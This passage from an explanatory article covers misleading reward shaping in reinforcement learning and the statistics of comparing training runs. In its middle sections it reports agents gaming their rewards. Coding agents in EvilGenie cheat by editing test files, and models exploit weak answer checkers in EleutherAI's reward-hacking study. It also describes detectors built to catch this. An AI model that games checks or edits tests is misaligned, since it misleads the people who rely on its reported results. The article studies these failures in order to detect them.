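| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | Almost indefinitely, beside the water |
| Fed, thirsty | −0.35 | One step, because a thirsty agent can't eat again |
| Hungry, thirsty | −1.0 | Until the agent gets back to the water |

Booth and colleagues found that the optimal policy for this reward is to keep drinking water, even though the ranking looks reasonable. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the smaller of the two grids they used. A successful trip begins with nine steps at 0.3 each. The agent then eats for about ten steps at 1 each, gets thirsty and walks nine steps back at −1 each. Ignoring discounting and the single step at −0.35, the trip earns 3.7 in 28 steps. Drinking for all 28 steps can earn 8.4. Most trips also go worse, because the agent has a 61% chance of getting thirsty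 before it reaches the food.

Lowering the 0.3 to zero would not alone fix the reward at this distance. Drinking would then earn nothing, but a successful trip would earn only about 1, and the more frequent failed trips would lose more than that. The −1 penalty causes this problem because it applies to every step of the agent's walk back to the water. Under the plain reward, the walk has no penalty, so any trip that ends in a meal is worth making.

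### Why designers make this mistake

Booth and colleagues propose that designers judge how good each situation is and forget that the agent adds up its rewards. They recorded what participants said as they worked and sorted the statements into themes. About 83% of participants rated situations this way, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that the agent might visit some situations more often than others. In 2015, Knox and Stone found the same short-sightedness among non-experts who trained agents with feedback.

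The explanation fits P25's reward closely, and it would also account for a bonus for touching a ball or a crash penalty that looks large but is smaller than the reward for half a trip. It is weaker as an explanation of which designers fail. Since 25 participants rated situations this way and only 16 submitted a reward that failed in the hardest layouts, at least nine of the 25 submitted one that passed. Knowing about accumulation also did not guarantee success. P23 remarked that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would collect it at the water instead of searching for food, yet P23's own reward gave 0.5 for that situation and failed when food and water were in opposite corners. Comparing the failure rates of designers who did and did not consider accumulation would test the explanation more directly.

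The failure rate was measured on students who had an hour to work on an unfamiliar puzzle. Professional designers may have weeks to notice an agent that never leaves the water, but they often have to balance dozens of terms instead of four numbers, with no known optimal policy to check the result against. The study doesn't show whether they do better or worse than the students.

Both studies also describe practice from some years ago. The driving papers date from 2017 to 2020, and Booth and colleagues published their results in 2023. Some projects from 2026, such as *Fiatlux*, record every reward term separately, which none of the eight driving papers did, but individual projects can't show whether most designers have changed their habits. Language models also now do some of the work, and they can make the same mistake. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a model-written reward led an agent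 to walk in circles.

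## Tests that reveal misleading shaping

Designers who work by trial and error discover a fault in a reward only after a training run, and only if they see the agent exploit it. Tests that take less compute can find some faults before any agent is trained. Other tests use numbers that training already produces, and the most informative tests compare trained agents.

### Ranking episodes before training

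Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks, most of which a designer can do on paper. A reward is faulty if it contains shaping without a safety guarantee, ranks two episodes in the opposite order from people, tolerates too much risk, or has a loophole that trained agents exploit. The other four checks are warnings that apply when the reward omits something the designers care about or counts something twice, or when the designers tuned it by trial and error or described the problem incompletely.

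The ranking check needs only two imagined episodes and agreement about which is better, as in the earlier comparison of a crashed car with a parked one. To test shaping, a designer can compare an episode that collects as much shaping reward as possible with one that simply does the task. In the original corridor, pacing has a return of 5 and the straight walk has a return of 2, so the designer can see before any training that the shaping favors pacing.

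The check for risk compares a gamble with a safe alternative. Suppose a car earns 100 points for a full 10-kilometre trip, loses 1,050 for a crash, and gets 0 for staying parked. A crash halfway through a trip then returns 50 − 1,050 = −1,000. A car that completes ten trips for every such crash averages 0, so driving scores higher than parking as long as the car covers more than 105 kilometres per crash. If the designers add a bonus for staying in lane, worth another 100 points over a full trip, the break-even distance falls to 52.5 kilometres, which halves the standard of safety even though the crash penalty is unchanged.

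Knox and colleagues did this calculation for nine published driving rewards. Even the most cautious would have scored driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.

These checks cover only the episodes that someone thinks of. A designer who had never imagined a boat circling in a lagoon would not have compared it with a boat that finishes the race. Knox and colleagues also did not train agents to test whether rewards that fail the checks lead to worse driving. Value iteration, which Booth and colleagues used on Hungry Thirsty, considers every possible behaviour but is practical only in small environments with known rules.

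### Scoring the agreement with people

The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* turns many such comparisons into one number. A trajectory is the record of an episode. People say which of two trajectories they prefer, for a list of pairs, and the designer computes the return of each trajectory under the proposed reward. The coefficient is

(A − D) / √((A + D + T₁)(A + D + T₂))

where A is the number of pairs on which the reward agrees with people and D the number on which it disagrees. T₁ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and T₂ counts those that tie only in people's judgement. The result runs from −1, for complete disagreement, to 1.

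The next table applies it to four corridor episodes, assuming that people want the agent to arrive quickly and that they consider standing still and pacing equally useless. In "Late arrival," the agent paces for 90 steps and then walks to the goal. The potential-based column uses the undiscounted version.

| Pair, with the preferred episode first | Returns with the step bonus | Returns with the potential |
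|---|---|---|
| Straight walk, standing still | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Straight walk, pacing | 2 and 5 (reversed) | 2 and 0 |
| Straight walk, late arrival | 2 and 6.5 (reversed) | 2 and 2 (tied) |
| Late arrival, standing still | 6.5 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Late arrival, pacing | 6.5 and 5 | 2 and 0 |
| Standing still, pacing (no preference) | 0 and 5 (not tied) | 0 and 0 |
| **Coefficient** | **0.18** | **0.89** |

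The potential-based reward scores slightly lower because it ties the two arrivals, a tie that discounting would break. The scores depend heavily on what is in the list. If it contained only the first pair, both rewards would score a perfect 1.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the coefficient helps people design rewards. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down between two flags. They watched 15 pairs of video clips with an expert's preferences marked. Whenever they changed a weight, they immediately saw each clip's new return, because nobody trained an agent during the session. Six of them also saw the coefficient.

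Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents on each final reward. The agents landed on the pad in 63% of episodes if the designer had seen the coefficient and in 20% if not. Designers who saw it also reported about 30% less mental workload, though they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

The difference in success is large but depends on very few people. The five participants without the coefficient had an average success of 0.20, with a standard error of 0.20. If the researchers calculated that error across participants, one person's reward must have worked nearly every time and the other four people's almost never. A second successful participant would have doubled the group's average. The group could also have worked out the agreement from the returns on screen, so the study tests the value of a summary number, not the value of comparing episodes.

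Designers who tune for a high coefficient can overfit the reward to the labelled pairs they use, so they need to hold some pairs back for a final check. The same applies to rewards learned from preferences, including those that Muslimani and colleagues train with a smoothed version of the coefficient.

### Distances between reward functions

Designers who have written the original reward separately can compare it with the shaped reward directly, without asking anyone for preferences. In 2021, Gleave and colleagues published a distance for comparing rewards, called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), that ignores potential-based shaping. Subtracting one reward from the other isn't informative, because even this harmless shaping changes the reward at almost every step.

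EPIC first converts each reward R into a standard form. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, the standard form is

R(s, a, s′) + the average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. Suppose a designer adds the potential-based term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R, and let m be the average potential of a random state. The additions inside the brackets then average

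γ(γm − Φ(s′)) − (γm − Φ(s)) − γ(γm − m) = Φ(s) − γΦ(s′)

This is the shaping term with its sign reversed, so the two cancel, and the shaped and unshaped rewards have the same standard form for any potential. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of moves and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for opposite rewards.

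Skalse and colleagues introduced a related family of distances, STARC, in 2024. STARC also puts rewards into a standard form and rescales them, but it accounts for where actions actually lead in the environment. They proved that the resulting distance gives both upper and lower bounds on how much task return an agent could lose in the worst case by optimising the wrong reward. To compute it, the designer has to know or estimate the environment's transition probabilities.

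A learning curve can be misleading even when the EPIC distance is zero. Suppose the designers of the corridor's potential-based shaping forgot to set the potential to zero where an episode stops, the mistake that let an agent gain return by waiting one step short of the goal. The distance would still be zero because EPIC's standard form removes potentials on the assumption that they cancel over an episode.

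A small positive EPIC distance is also hard to interpret, because EPIC computes its correlation over a chosen mix of moves, and an agent in training may concentrate on the few where the rewards differ most. Muslimani and colleagues preferred their own coefficient because distances like EPIC require the true reward. That requirement is less of a problem for shaping if the designers kept the original reward.

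### Tracing a rise in return to one term

Logging each reward term during training takes almost no extra work. Suppose a robot has to pick up a part and place it in a tray, and earns 5 for a successful placement. The designers add a potential-based reward for approaching the part, 0.5 each time the gripper closes on it, and a small penalty for effort. The table shows invented averages per episode at four checkpoints (saved versions of the agent).

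| Checkpoint | Placement | Approach | Grasp | Effort | Shaped return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 10% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.5 | −0.9 | 4.5 | 40% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 5.0 | −0.8 | 6.6 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 9.0 | −0.7 | 9.7 | 10% |

Shaped return rises at every checkpoint. It gains 5.2 from the second to the fourth because the grasp bonus adds 6.5 and lower effort adds 0.2, while the placement reward falls by 1.5. The bonus is 0.5 per grasp, and the robot now grasps the part 18 times per episode. It is probably putting the part down and picking it up again.

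The grasp bonus had also more than doubled between the first two checkpoints, when the robot was improving at the task, so a growing shaping term is not necessarily a fault. The designers need the success rate in the last column to tell the two periods apart. They also need to log the reward terms before the software rescales them. Bahrpeyma notes that many systems normalise the combined reward during training, which can alter the balance between the task reward and the shaping.

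*When LLM Reward Design Fails* automates this comparison. After a 500-episode trial, the software raises an alarm if the average shaped reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. On the invented robot, this rule would raise an alarm at checkpoint 1, when nothing is wrong, but not at checkpoint 3, when success has already begun to fall. A rule that compared each checkpoint with the previous one would do better here. The researchers call their rule a heuristic and report false alarms in some environments. They switch it off for running and hopping robots, which have no success signal.

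Their experiments also give little support to the alarm, which they used to tell a language model what to fix in a reward function. Performance dropped sharply when the model received the training figures without a description of likely faults. Giving it the same list of common faults for every reward recovered much of the loss. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing which mistakes to look for, and the experiments only partly isolate what the alarm added.

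### A second, stricter scorer

If a program decides whether the agent has succeeded, designers can train the agent on that program's score alone while running a more careful program beside it and logging the difference between the two scores. A growing gap means that the agent is earning more reward than its answers merit. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 programming problems whose answer checkers contain 26 kinds of deliberate weakness, and they gave each problem a secure checker as well.

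In the training run that EleutherAI shows, the gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the gaps arose because the weak checker had too few tests and passed programs with honest mistakes, not because of the planted weaknesses. Someone studying whether models learn to cheat has to separate these mistakes from exploits of the planted weaknesses. A designer who wants to know whether reward still tracks working code can count both, since the code is wrong either way.

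The test needs a scorer that is reliably better than the one used in training, and holding back extra tests may not be enough. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave programming agents easy opportunities to cheat, such as editing the test files, and checked several detection methods against human review. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, while held-out tests improved detection only slightly. If designers start training on the stricter scorer, an agent can learn to satisfy that one too, and the designers then need another independent check.

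### Comparing finished agents

The basic test is to score every trained agent on the original reward, whichever reward it trained on. Scoring the agents on the shaped reward as well helps locate the cause of a failure. Suppose an agent trained with shaping does worse at the task than one trained without it. If the shaped agent has the higher shaped return, the shaped reward ranks the two agents in the wrong order. If it has the lower shaped return, it failed to maximise even the reward it trained on, so the learning algorithm or its settings may be at fault. This comparison misses anything the original reward leaves out, such as the local rules in the simulated café.

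Removing one term at a time can show which term is responsible. For the robot, the designers could retrain from scratch without the grasp bonus, or continue from checkpoint 2 with the bonus switched off. Continuing takes less training and tests more directly whether the bonus caused the later decline, because the robot has already learned to grasp. Retraining tests whether the robot needed the bonus to learn to grasp.

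Removing one shaping term at a time can miss faults that involve two terms, such as the bonus for staying near the water and the penalty for walking back to it in P25's reward. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of compute, since four shaping terms have 16 combinations and each needs several training runs.

For shaping that changes during training, Bahrpeyma also recommends freezing the shaping and continuing to train. If the agent does equally well with frozen shaping, the changes were unnecessary. A comparison with an unshaped agent can't show this, because it measures the value of having any shaping.

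### Giving the agent bad guidance

Helpful shaping can hide a fault in a method, as it did in the 2015 advice method that Behboudian and colleagues corrected. Bahrpeyma recommends testing with deliberately wrong signals when a method's designers claim it tolerates imperfect guidance.

The test can also expose mistakes in code that is supposed to preserve the best policy. Suppose the corridor's designers reverse their potential, so that it equals 0.1 times the distance to the goal. If they set the potential to zero when an episode ends, the straight walker gets a shaped return of 0 and every agent that fails gets −1. If they forget, an agent that walks away from the goal for all 100 steps ends at a distance of 110 and gets 10, while the straight walker still gets 0. With the helpful potential, the straight walker had the highest return in the table despite the same mistake, so a designer who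 tested only that potential could have missed it.

A poor result with bad guidance does not prove such a mistake, because a correct method may need much longer to overcome a bad potential. The designers can tell the two cases apart by comparing the returns of a successful and a failed episode by hand, as here.

A random signal, like Shao and colleagues' coin-toss reward, tests whether the designers' choice of bonuses mattered. If a shaping term works as well after they shuffle it across steps, they have no evidence that the choice helped.

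### Changing the environment and watching episodes

Some faults appear only in conditions the designers did not try. At least 11 of the 30 rewards in Booth and colleagues' study failed only when the food and water were further apart. Bahrpeyma recommends safety tests that include unfamiliar states and a search for profitable cycles, in which the agent gains reward by repeatedly returning to the same place.

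Raising the time limit can reveal such cycles without further training. If the corridor's episodes last 200 steps instead of 100, the straight walker's shaped return stays at 2, but the pacing agent's doubles from 5 to 10. When a task should end at a goal, a return that grows with the time limit means the agent is earning reward for something other than finishing. The test is less useful for a walking robot, which should keep earning reward for as long as it walks.

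Watching episodes can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. A few random clips from the robot's fourth checkpoint would probably show failures without explaining them. The designers would learn more from the failed episodes with the highest shaped return, because training reinforces those failures most.

To test the viewer's suspicion, Knox and colleagues suggest taking an episode with the unwanted behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the two returns. In one of the robot's failed episodes, 18 grasps at 0.5 each give a return of 9. In the edited version, the robot grasps the part once and places it, for a return of 0.5 + 5 = 5.5. Leaving the smaller terms aside, the failed episode has the higher return, so regrasping is a loophole and not just clumsiness. Cutting the grasp bonus to 0.2 would reverse the order, with 3.6 for the failed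 episode and 5.2 for the edited one, but only until the robot learned to grasp faster. Giving the bonus only once per episode would remove the loophole.

### What a published study should report

Readers of a paper can rarely run these tests themselves, so they depend on the reported results. In August 2026 Bahrpeyma proposed nine criteria for studies of shaping that changes during training. Most also apply to fixed shaping.

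| What the study reports | What readers cannot conclude without it |
|---|---|
| An unshaped baseline | That the shaping caused the gain |
| The best available fixed potential | That the shaping had to change during training |
| A version with the changes frozen | That the changes helped, apart from the shaping's content |
| Comparable tuning effort for each method | That the method is better, and not just better tuned |
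| A deliberately wrong shaping signal | That the method tolerates bad guidance |
| Details such as final states and stored experience | That a proved guarantee applies to the actual code |
| The task criterion throughout training | That a higher shaping signal means better performance |
| The number of seeds and the spread of results | That the difference is larger than chance variation |
| Whether the task is naturally sparse | That the result applies to naturally sparse tasks |

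Comparable tuning is easy to overlook. A designer who adjusts the shaping weights 44 times, like the average participant who saw the alignment coefficient, has had 44 chances to find a good setting, compared with one for an unshaped baseline with default settings. The last criterion concerns the common shortcut of making a sparse task by deleting the regular rewards from an existing benchmark. The environment may still have a smooth structure that makes shaping unusually easy.

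Bahrpeyma proposed the criteria as a standard for future work but did not check published studies against them, so it is still unclear how much of the evidence for shaping would meet them. The closest thing to such a check is Knox and colleagues' older review of driving papers, which used different questions.

### When the task metric is missing or unreliable

Most of the tests during and after training require a measure of task performance, but designers often use shaping when performance is hard to measure. Measuring it may require a person's time or a physical robot, and a task such as writing a helpful reply may have no agreed measure.

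If the only problem with the metric is that measuring it takes a lot of resources, designers can measure it less often. Success rates at the four checkpoints are enough to reveal the robot's decline, so designers don't need one after every update. They can also use the term log, which takes no extra resources, to decide when to measure, for instance after one term starts to grow much faster than the rest.

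The ranking check, the alignment coefficient and Knox and colleagues' edited episodes all work without a metric, because they only need people to judge which of two episodes is better. Doubling the time limit also works without one, and exposes cycles that an agent can repeat to raise its return. These tests can show that a reward is faulty, but passing them doesn't show that an agent has improved.

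Designers who train an agent from a fixed set of recorded data have fewer ways to test for misleading shaping, because they cannot collect new episodes. Bahrpeyma warns that a rise in shaped return in this setting may come from a learned reward function extrapolating to unfamiliar situations. Recorded episodes with known outcomes can provide a partial check if the designers keep them out of training.

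Misleading shaping is hardest to detect when the available metric is itself a proxy, such as a language model's grade. Designers can test the grader by changing answers in ways whose effect they already know. *RubricRobustness*, a tool for testing automatic graders, takes answers that a grader has scored and reverses statements, deletes parts or adds irrelevant text, which should lower the score. A second test changes only the style, which should not affect the score. One of the learned judges of mathematical reasoning described earlier failed this second test.

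*Evaluator stress tests*, developed in 2025, combine such changes into an automatic detector. When their developers evaluated them on simulated tasks, the tests caught 82% of the episodes that experts had labelled as reward hacking, and 22% of the alarms were false. On language-model outputs, they caught 79%, and 26% of the alarms were false. The method needs a clearly defined objective, so it can't determine what the metric should have been.

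Those false-alarm figures would also be worse where hacking is rare. About 21% of the labelled episodes in the simulated tasks were hacked, so the detector wrongly flagged about 6% of the clean ones. If only 1% of episodes were hacked and the detector worked equally well, nearly nine out of ten alarms would be false. A designer could use such a detector to choose which episodes to watch, but not to count how many were hacked. Bahrpeyma similarly recommends held-out evaluators and periodic human audits to reduce exploitation, but insists that neither replaces testing the final agent on the original task.

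## How much return varies between runs and episodes

Most tests for misleading shaping end by comparing two averages. For example, the robot that regrasped its part succeeded in 40% of episodes at its second checkpoint and 30% at its third. If its designers had run ten episodes at each checkpoint, that decline would be just one more failed episode. To judge such a difference, they need to know how much the measurement would change if they repeated it, which depends on whether they repeat only the test or the training as well.

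### Episodes, runs and checkpoints

The same agent can get a different result each time it is tested because of a new starting position, random events in the environment or randomness in its own choices. Some tests lack this variation. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Latent Bridge*, initially tested agents on Atari video games by having them always take the action they rated most probable. In some games, all 12 test episodes then followed the same course, so the 12 scores gave no more information than one. One of the two designs being compared seemed to lead on Seaquest and the other on Q*bert, but the designs tied on both games once the agents chose their actions with some randomness.

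*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) attributes the variation between training runs to the neural network's random starting weights and each agent's own stream of experience, likening them to nature and nurture. What an agent has learned affects which actions it tries, and therefore what data it learns from next, so a small early difference can grow.

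Performance also rises and falls within a single run, because every update changes the policy. An average over many runs hides these swings. Patterson and colleagues trained 50 agents with DQN on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The median agent's learning curve fluctuated considerably more than the average curve.

### Why more episodes cannot replace more runs

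Suppose researchers train n agents and test each of them over m episodes. The return of any one episode is the method's true average, plus an amount shared by all episodes of that training run, plus an amount particular to the episode. If σ_run and σ_episode are the standard deviations of those two amounts, and the runs and episodes are independent, the variance of the overall mean is

σ_run²/n + σ_episode²/(nm)

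The number of episodes, m, appears only in the second term. The square root of the whole expression is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured mean and the true mean. The table uses σ_run = 40 and σ_episode = 120.

| Runs | Episodes per run | Run term | Episode term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 320 | 288 | 24.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 320 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 80 | 72 | 12.3 |

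The third row has a smaller error than the second, even though it uses only 200 test episodes rather than 500. With five runs, even an unlimited number of episodes would leave a standard error of 17.9. Twenty runs take four times as much training as five, so researchers are tempted to add episodes instead.

A common mistake is to pool the episodes. If the researchers in the second row treated their 500 episodes as 500 independent results, they would calculate a standard error of 5.7, less than a third of the true figure. They can avoid this by averaging each run's episodes first and then calculating the spread of the five averages, which includes variation both between runs and between episodes.

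Li and Shi reported 12 results per agent, pooled from three seeds with four episodes each. The seeds controlled the games, not the training, so the results indicate how reliably the existing agents play but not how well a newly trained agent would do.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separately measured variation between runs and between evaluations of the same run, for agents with and without memory in a collection of grid worlds. Detecting a true gap of five percentage points would take 43 seeds with one evaluation per run and 36 with three. The number of seeds needed is roughly proportional to the variance, so only about a quarter of the variance came from the evaluations. Even with noiseless evaluations, the researchers would have needed more than 30 seeds.

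That study also identifies variation between test maps, which more seeds or episodes cannot reduce. Its agents played on a fixed set of maps, so a claim about maps in general would need more maps. Similarly, if a language model writes the shaping reward, its reward functions can differ widely in quality, as they did in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. Training more agents on one of those functions would measure that function precisely, but not the variation between functions.

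### Averaging or choosing checkpoints

If researchers test only the final checkpoint, the swings within a run become part of σ_run, because some runs stop at a high point and others at a low one. Testing several late checkpoints reduces this part. Suppose these swings account for 900 of the 1,600 in σ_run² and are independent from one checkpoint to the next. With five runs of 100 episodes each, the standard error is 18.7 if researchers play every episode at the final checkpoint and 13.7 if they spread each run's episodes over the last ten checkpoints.

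In practice, neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so averaging their returns reduces variance less than it would if they were independent. The average also describes a typical late checkpoint, not the agent the designers will use. If a shaping term starts to mislead the agent late in training, the average hides part of the resulting decline.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest test score biases that score upward. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each is tested on ten episodes. If σ_episode is 120, each score has a standard error of 38 from the episodes alone, and the highest score will be about 58 points too high on average. Keeping the best checkpoint is still reasonable, but the designers should test it again on new episodes and report the second score.

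### Standard deviations, standard errors and intervals

A *standard deviation* describes how far individual results typically lie from their average. In the example, when each run is averaged over ten episodes, the run averages have a standard deviation of √(40² + 120²/10), or about 55. Adding runs makes the estimate of this standard deviation more accurate but does not make the standard deviation smaller. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of runs, so it shrinks towards zero as n grows.

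A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true mean in 95% of repeated studies. The usual formula is the measured mean plus or minus t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the run averages and n is the number of runs. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and allows for the uncertainty in s. It is 4.303 for three runs and 2.262 for ten, and approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows.

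A *tolerance interval* is a range that contains at least a chosen share of runs, such as 90%, with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. It describes individual runs rather than their mean.

The next table applies these definitions to the example, assuming that the run averages are normally distributed and that s equals its true value of 55.

| Runs | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Tolerance interval for 90% of runs |
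|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | ±495 | about ±1,700 |
| 3 | 32 | ±137 | about ±460 |
| 5 | 25 | ±68 | about ±240 |
| 10 | 17 | ±39 | about ±160 |
| 20 | 12 | ±26 | about ±130 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | about ±90 |

A researcher comparing which of two training methods is better on average needs the confidence interval. A company that will train and deploy one agent has more use for the tolerance interval, because that agent may fall anywhere in the range. Computing a tolerance interval of this kind without assuming a normal distribution requires at least 46 runs.

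Readers also need to know what the error bars in a graph represent. Some papers draw one standard error on each side of the mean. With five runs whose returns are normally distributed, these bars include the true mean only about 63% of the time. They are just over a third as long as the 95% interval.

### What researchers found by repeating runs

Concern about these problems became widespread in 2018, when Henderson and colleagues published a study of why results in the field were hard to reproduce. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) recount in *How Many Random Seeds?* that Henderson's group ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and different seeds. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the two learning curves could look as if they came from different algorithms. All the papers Henderson's group reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, and some reported only the average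 of their best runs. The group also found that different implementations of the same algorithm, with the same settings, gave drastically different results. Running more seeds on one implementation would not reveal this variation.

Colas and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between two sets of runs of the same code, an implementation of a control algorithm called DDPG. Each set had five runs on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and each run's score was averaged over its last 100 evaluation episodes. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, gave a p-value of 0.031, below the usual threshold of 0.05. A second method put the 95% interval for the difference at 259 to 1,564 points.

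The same study also measured how often false alarms occur. It repeatedly drew two random groups of equal size from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested them for a difference. Because both groups came from the same algorithm, any difference was due to chance. A test with a threshold of 0.05 should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. With groups of five runs, Welch's test did so slightly more often than that, and the bootstrap did so about 10% of the time. The measurement covers one algorithm on one task, but it followed the standard practice of the time.

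Even the estimated spread is unreliable with so few runs. In another of their comparisons, five runs gave standard deviations of 1,341 for one version of DDPG and 990 for a second. With ten runs the figures were 1,086 and 1,454, so the second version now appeared more variable than the first. A researcher who uses five pilot runs to decide how many runs a study needs can therefore choose far too few.

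*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger and more recent measurement, using a set of simulated tasks in which agents have to earn reward while limiting a separate safety cost. Its software trains agents fast enough that the team could run eight methods with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. They expressed half the width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the mean, then averaged it over methods, tasks, and both reward and cost.

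| Seeds | Half-width of the interval, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | about 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

These scores averaged 128 evaluation episodes per agent, so variation between episodes probably contributed little to the interval's width. The steep early drop in width is partly built into the interval's formula, as in the invented example above, where the half-width also falls fastest between two and five runs. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that gains beyond five seeds are small on most tasks, and they used ten in their main experiments. Small gains from further seeds do not mean that five are enough, since an interval of 22% on either side is too wide to detect a 10% improvement.

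The averages also combine very different tasks. With ten seeds, the interval was about 5% of the mean on the two easiest tasks and about 30% on the three hardest, where an agent occasionally fails to learn anything useful. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 and gave no sign of the wider variation. The reward for the navigation and pushing tasks includes shaping terms for progress towards the goal, so the reward figures for those tasks are shaped return.

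Some methods vary less. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), which trained agents to reach goals using fixed sets of recorded data, reports that the variance between seeds was small, averaging between 0.0025 and 0.0043 depending on the environment. Success rates were measured from 0 to 1, so these variances correspond to standard deviations of 5 to 6.6 percentage points. That is small compared with the large differences the study was looking for, but big enough to obscure a gain of two or three points.

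*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) found that variability can depend on the method even when the robot and task stay the same. Its robot-arm policies learned by imitating demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning, and it compared the spread between separately trained models with the spread between repeated tests of one model. The researchers detected no difference between models trained with one method. With another, Diffusion Policy, two models both missed the ball with their first grasp, but one recovered and reached it in 7 of 10 episodes and the other in 2 of 20. A designer therefore can't reuse an estimate of σ_run from a different method on the same task.

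### When the mean describes no actual agent

Means and standard deviations summarize results well when the results cluster around one value, but returns often do not. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car and found two clusters. The most likely return was about −450, but a smaller group of agents scored about −250, which raised the mean to about −425.

Shaping is likely to produce two-peaked results, because an agent tends either to learn the task or to settle into collecting the bonus. Suppose 60% of the runs under some shaped reward learn the task perfectly and 40% never succeed. The average success rate is 60%, although each agent's own rate is either 100% or 0%. All five agents would succeed in about 8% of five-run studies. Those studies would measure a standard deviation of zero, and their confidence intervals would shrink to a single point at 100%.

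Rare failures cause a similar problem. On PuddleWorld, a navigation task, about 5% of Patterson and colleagues' DQN runs ended very badly. A set of ten runs has about a 60% chance of including none of these failures, and the researchers examined one such set. Four of the types of interval they calculated from it were too optimistic and missed the true mean, as estimated from 250 runs. About 20 runs were enough for an interval that reflected the spread, and about 30 for an accurate mean.

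An episode's time limit can hide a long tail of very low returns. In Mountain Car, an agent loses a point per step, so one that never gets up the hill scores −200 under a limit of 200 steps and −10,000 under a limit of 10,000. Patterson and colleagues found that short limits made average performance look better and variation look much smaller. If two studies of the same method use different limits, their standard deviations are not comparable.

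### The interquartile mean

In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues proposed the *interquartile mean*, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so a few extreme runs cannot dominate it. When there are outliers, it needs fewer runs than the ordinary mean to give a stable answer, which is its main advantage when every run takes days.

Whether it gives the right answer depends on why the outliers occurred. The table shows invented success rates for eight hypothetical runs with shaping and eight without.

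| | Success rates (%) | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped | 0, 0, 70, 75, 80, 80, 85, 90 | 60 | 76 |
| Unshaped | 60, 62, 63, 65, 65, 67, 68, 70 | 65 | 65 |

The shaped agents score 11 points higher on the interquartile mean but 5 points lower on the ordinary mean. If the two runs that scored zero come from agents that learned to collect the bonus and ignore the task, the interquartile mean discards the runs that a study of misleading shaping is meant to find.

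Patterson and colleagues make this objection about DQN, which occasionally failed disastrously in nearly every environment they tried. Some of its agents flew off into space in Lunar Lander, and others learned to jump off a cliff immediately in every episode. They argue that dropping those runs ignores the algorithm's shortcomings. They do recommend the statistic for combining scores from many different environments, which they say is the use its designers had in mind. Among the Atari games, Pong is nearly trivial and *Montezuma's Revenge* is nearly impossible, and either can distort an average while providing little information about the agents.

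Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) accept in *Position*, a paper on the limits of benchmarking, that the interquartile mean is more efficient, but they use the ordinary mean because they want the worst runs to count. The ordinary mean seems the better choice for shaped agents, reported alongside the share of runs that failed. In the example, knowing that two of eight runs never succeeded is more useful than either average.

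### The bootstrap with few runs

The *bootstrap* calculates a confidence interval without assuming a normal distribution. A program draws n values at random from the n run averages, allowing repeats, and takes their mean. It does this thousands of times. The 95% confidence interval spans the middle 95% of those means.

With very few runs, the bootstrap interval is too narrow. Resampling five values produces a spread that is too small by a factor of √(4/5). Taking the middle 95% is also equivalent to using a multiplier of roughly 1.96, while the t formula uses 2.776 for five runs. Together these make the bootstrap interval about 63% as wide as the t interval. With 20 runs it is 91% as wide, and the difference hardly matters. The narrowness of the interval with few runs explains much of the excess of false alarms that Colas and colleagues measured.

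Researchers draw different advice from these facts. Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's t-test and say nobody should use the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap by default, and the t interval only after checking that the data look close enough to a normal distribution. Both positions are defensible because the two methods fail in different circumstances. The t interval accounts for a small number of runs but assumes a normal distribution. The bootstrap doesn't assume a particular distribution, but it needs the sample to resemble the full range of outcomes. If a training method fails in one run out of 20 and none of the five runs in a study failed, resampling those five can't produce a failure, and the t formula can't account for one either.

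Other interval formulas make fewer assumptions but need far more data. In one of Patterson and colleagues' comparisons, one such conservative interval needed as many as 1,000 runs to distinguish DQN from another algorithm, while the bootstrap needed 30.

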